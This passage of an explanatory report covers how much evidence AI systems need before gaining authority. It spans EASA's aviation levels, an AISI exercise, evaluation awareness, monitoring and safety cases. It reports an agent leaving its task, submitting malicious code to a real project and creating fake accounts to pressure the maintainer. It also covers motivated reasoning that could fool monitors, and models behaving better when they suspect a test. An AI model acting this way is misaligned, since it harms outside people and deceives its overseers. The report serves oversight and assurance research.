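The rule of three suggests how large each expansion should be. After *n* clean decisions, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* decisions could include roughly 3*m*/*n* failures. After 3,000 clean decisions, the bank should be ready for as many as 30 failures in the next 30,000, or six in the next 6,000. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started out knowing almost nothing would see only a one in 11 chance of getting through ten times as many further decisions without a failure.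 This matters little for frozen payments, which the bank can put right, but it is a strong reason to expand in small steps when failures could kill.

### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has one of the most detailed official schemes for tying a machine's authority to evidence. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and it sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. The table combines the definitions from its March 2024 concept paper with the lowest level from EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

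| EASA level | What the AI does | Human's authority | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user | Not specified | None: it has no link to a decision |
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full | Advisory |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Full | Advisory |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Full | Advisory if the person decides, primary if the system does |
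| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Primary |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override some decisions when alerted | Limited | Primary for those decisions, otherwise sole |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Sole |

The backup stage is missing, as it is in Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A system receives the highest level any of its functions reaches, and applicants who are unsure between two levels must assume the higher one.

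The evidence EASA expects depends on how much decision authority the AI has and how much harm a failure could do. Its 2024 paper would at first exclude machine learning from components with the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. It would limit systems that learn from unlabelled data to level D, because methods of assuring them are less mature. When developers can't fully explain or verify a system, they may have to monitor its output and be able to switch to a conventional backup.

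EASA also asks developers to show that their evidence covers all the conditions in which the system will operate. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing those conditions into cells and checking each one. This quickly becomes difficult because ten conditions, such as wind speed and visibility, with ten ranges each, produce ten billion combinations.

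The September paper explains that the levels follow the principle that assurance should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Similarly, in the bank's example, a clerk who catches 80% of errors reduces the evidence the software needs. But a hurried glance isn't full verification, and EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. It advises regulators to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic. This matters because the levels mainly describe formal authority, so a system could still be classed as level 1B if users approve its advice without reading it.

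None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules, covering levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. For level 3, which is at an earlier stage, EASA released draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August.

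*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft, describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system would monitor the AI in place of a human. Such a system wouldn't get bored, but Butler and Finelli's warning applies, because the two programs may fail on the same unusual case. The developer would need evidence about their joint failures, which is the hardest kind to collect.

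The draft would also let a system that makes flying safer overall meet an assurance requirement one level lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. There is a good argument for this, since people can die if a demand for unobtainable proof keeps a system that prevents accidents out of use. But the estimate of how many accidents the system prevents may come from the same limited trials as the rest of the evidence, so a regulator could count those trials twice. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has rejected the idea that AI needs less control or understanding than other systems.

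According to the summary, developers could also gather data through "shadow operations", which resemble silent running. Such evidence also goes out of date. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval, and EASA expects organisations to keep reassessing safety with data from actual use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots and reserves the highest for systems with a process for checking whether the existing evidence still justifies their authority. A bank could do a simple version of this by returning its software to silent running whenever it retrains the model or accepts a new kind of payment.

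## Assurance for AI systems whose aims are uncertain

A fraud filter can only score payments, so a bank that tests it on enough realistic payments learns most of what it needs to know. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses how to pursue a goal, and with internet access it can affect people unconnected with its task. It may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, in which case a long clean test record proves much less than the rule of three suggests.

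An organisation that gives an agent authority therefore needs evidence of its alignment as well as its accuracy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and keeps within its limits. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test has to find out whether a model will misbehave, whereas a capability test shows what it can do. Hawk-Eye doesn't need an alignment test because, although it can misplace a bounce, it wouldn't do so to get a particular result.

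### An agent that left its task

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

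In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

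Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. AISI researchers tested whether better information would have stopped it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

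With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Also adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers therefore didn't predict its conduct, which is a problem for testing agents by questioning them. Five other models also frequently attacked after answering that this would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question's wording. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct.

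The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer's project would be just as likely to use one. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training information to confirm this.

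Such reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic concluded from a separate incident that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests that such incidents are rare. The search was not fully independent, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

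### Why a clean test may prove little

AISI's researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the July incident was a fluke. They ran eight models through them two to five times each and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
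| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor may be a success of alignment training, but the researchers could not tell how much of it came from better aims and how much from the later models recognising the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of Anthropic's later models. The reasons for low rates also differ between models. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

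Awareness of being evaluated has since become almost universal in at least one test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple model shows how much evidence this could destroy. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves in a share *u* of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *q* of the test cases, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

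(1 − *q*)*u*.

When *q* is 0.96, the observed rate is a twenty-fifth of *u*. In a run of 3,000 clean cases, the agent would have suspected nothing in only 120. By the rule of three, those 120 cases show only that *u* is below about 1 in 40, not 1 in 1,000.

An AI agent may mention that it could be in a test and then act exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published guidance for Claude, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls it "evaluation invariance". Counting how often an agent suspects a test doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, which is the more important measure.

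Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 leaves this question largely open. Help Net Security (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than the company's other recent models did, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

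Anthropic also examined the model's internal states for unvoiced suspicions that it was being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers could estimate the effect by altering the internal states associated with awareness and seeing whether behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have enough access to do this. Otherwise, it argues, governments may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about keeping control of their systems.

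Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, even if the model thought the test was a simulation. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its staff's real use of a model. An agent that attacks people it believes are simulated may therefore attack real ones, as Mythos 5 did.

### How far people already trust agents

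Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from the advisory stage to the primary stage, where they watch the agent and step in. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

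Large companies give agents much of the work but still involve people in most of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The figure describes who did the work, so a human may still have decided whether to accept the remaining 12% or so.

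### Four ways to decide how much assurance to require

Assessors could set the standard by the user's role, using Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which run from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. This is practical because designers choose the role, and an assessor can check whether the agent stops to ask when it should more directly than anyone can inspect its aims. But the role reveals little about what is at stake. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that moves a bank's money could both have a user who only observes.

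A standard based on possible harm would treat those two agents differently. It would also apply at every formal stage, since advice that an official signs without reading has the same effect as a final decision. The reasoning, given in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), is that an agent can do more harm if it has more access and works in a higher-stakes setting. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, and can include those that only advise, if their advice materially influences decisions.

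This standard also allows for the possibility that a better-behaved model may be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but noted that it was also its most capable and the one people used most autonomously. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, incidents rise fivefold.

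Predicting the harm is difficult. AISI did not foresee that an exercise in a simulated network would lead an agent to pressure a stranger. If an assessor assumes that an agent with internet access might do anything, almost every such agent belongs in the highest category, and the standard no longer distinguishes between them.

Safety cases deal with uncertainty about an AI system's aims by requiring the developer to argue that a particular deployment is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something close to one. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware they are being tested more often than the company believes.

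Numbered claims are useful because a new finding can count against one of them. Suppose a developer puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 2%, and the chance that its safeguards would then fail at 40%. The combined risk is 0.8%. If the developer learns that its model recognises most tests and raises the first figure to 10%, the combined risk rises to 4%. Anthropic made a similar revision, in words rather than figures, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

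The main objection is that developers write these arguments about their own products. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this one for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's report, so they could check the argument's logic but not the underlying evidence. The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepted the low rating for Mythos 5.2, but described Anthropic's way of assessing new models against its risk thresholds as gathering data "and then we vibe".

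One strict proposal is to withhold final authority until somebody can verify the system's aims. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that risks to people grow as users give up control. The case for withholding authority is strongest for agents that can tell when they are being tested, because they might behave well in tests even if their aims are bad. Authority granted by mistake could also be hard to take back if people come to depend on the system, a concern raised in the literature on gradual disempowerment.

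Opponents can object that if an AI system must wait for final authority until its aims are verified, it may never get it, because nobody knows how to verify them. People would then lose whatever good the system could do with that authority. Opponents can also point out that organisations give final authority to employees whose aims they can't verify. The comparison is imperfect, because copies of one model might make all of an organisation's decisions, while a dishonest employee makes only her own. The system could also still advise, or make decisions that a human can reverse, so what people lose depends on how much final authority would add.

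### An agent that approves software changes

Suppose the bank makes 2,000 changes a month to the software that runs its payments, and AI agents write most of them. Another agent checks each change for faults and hidden dangers before it goes live. The open-source maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was doing the same job. The table shows what each proposal would require as the checking agent gains authority.

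| Stage | User's role | Possible harm | Safety case | Verified aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Engineers can inspect and reject every recommendation | Engineers reject bad advice in practice | An argument that bad advice rarely reaches live software | Nothing extra, because engineers decide |
| Backup | The agent rules only when staff ask, and only on the disputed change | Rulings are sound on the most dangerous changes | An argument that the agent is right when engineers are wrong | Verification, unless a human can reverse the ruling |
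| Primary | The agent stops for approval wherever its designers intended | Engineers can undo the worst change before it does serious damage | An argument that monitoring will expose a bad approval in time | Proof that engineers can still reverse decisions |
| Sole | The agent stays within its limits, and the off-switch works | The bank could survive the worst change the agent might approve | An argument that holds even if the agent recognises tests | Verification before the step |

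At the **advisory stage**, the bank can plant 20 flawed changes, each with a recommendation to approve it. If the engineers let 12 through, the agent is already deciding most outcomes, and the harm-based standard would require the evidence needed for the primary stage. The user's-role standard could miss the problem because the engineers still have the authority to refuse. Since there is no earlier stage, the bank should return the agent to silent running until its engineers have enough time and training to check its advice.

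At the backup stage, only identified staff should be allowed to ask the agent for a ruling, because an AI author could otherwise appeal every refusal. The bank also needs to know whether the agent favours code written by copies of itself. It can submit the same 200 flawed changes twice, labelled once as written by a human and once as written by the agent's own model. If the agent approves 10 under the first label and 30 under the second, the difference is too large to blame on chance, and the bank should go back to using the agent only for advice.

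At the primary stage, random audits can track the rate of ordinary mistakes, but they are poor at catching a single deliberate one. If staff recheck 100 of the 2,000 changes each month, a given change has only a 5% chance of being checked. Staff should therefore check every change that affects access to money, the monitoring system or the agent's own permissions, and sample the rest.

General security monitoring may be too slow to catch an agent. In AISI's exercise, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and security staff noticed it on 28 July through a network alert. A second AI system could watch the agent continuously, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected.

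An ordinary bad approval should count towards the error rate, but one confirmed case in which the agent knowingly approved a change that broke the rules and gave a false account of it should be enough to return the agent to the advisory stage. The bank relies on the agent's explanations to interpret its other decisions, so one false explanation casts doubt on the whole record. The backup stage would be too lenient because the agent's rulings there would still replace an engineer's.

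At the **sole stage**, no engineer can reverse an approved change. This is more drastic for software than for payments, because fixing a bad change requires another change, which the agent would also have to approve. The agent might also approve changes to the software that limits it or switches it off, so the bank would have to keep that software entirely outside the agent's authority and test the off-switch regularly. The bank should return the agent to the primary stage or an earlier one if there is evidence that it behaves differently when it suspects a test, or if it tries to alter its own limits at all.

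The bank would gain very little by giving the agent final authority. Engineers who can reverse a change don't slow down the changes they leave alone, so the primary stage already provides nearly all the speed. Withholding final authority is therefore the right policy for this agent, even if its aims are probably fine. The policy would be a much greater drawback in share trading, where a reversible trade is of little use to the other party.

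The bank should also treat its approval of the agent as temporary. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, therefore argues in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* for releasing systems in stages and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. The bank should review the agent again whenever the model has a new version or is involved in serious misconduct at another organisation.

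AISI set itself explicit conditions of this kind. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it had made those changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.
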